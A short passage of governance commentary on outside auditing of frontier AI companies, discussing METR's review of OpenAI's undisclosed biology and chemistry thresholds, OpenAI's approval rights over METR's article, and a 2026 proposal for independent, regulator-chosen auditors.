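METR asked what results would make OpenAI classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore check much of the testing, but not whether the results stayed below the thresholds. METR suggests that a company could at least share its thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each round of tests, which would let it update them without fitting them to the results.

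METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's article. METR says the approval didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one. A company has good reason to keep details of dangerous training private, but much less reason to control what an auditor says about the company's own criteria.

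*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, includes deep and timely access and independent auditors among its principles. It also examines the risks of having the audited company pay. As with Concordia AI's work for DeepSeek, an auditor hired by the developer may want to be hired again. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and charging the developer a fixed fee. The auditor could then publish the assumed attacker, the estimate, its range and the limit while keeping the attack methods secret.
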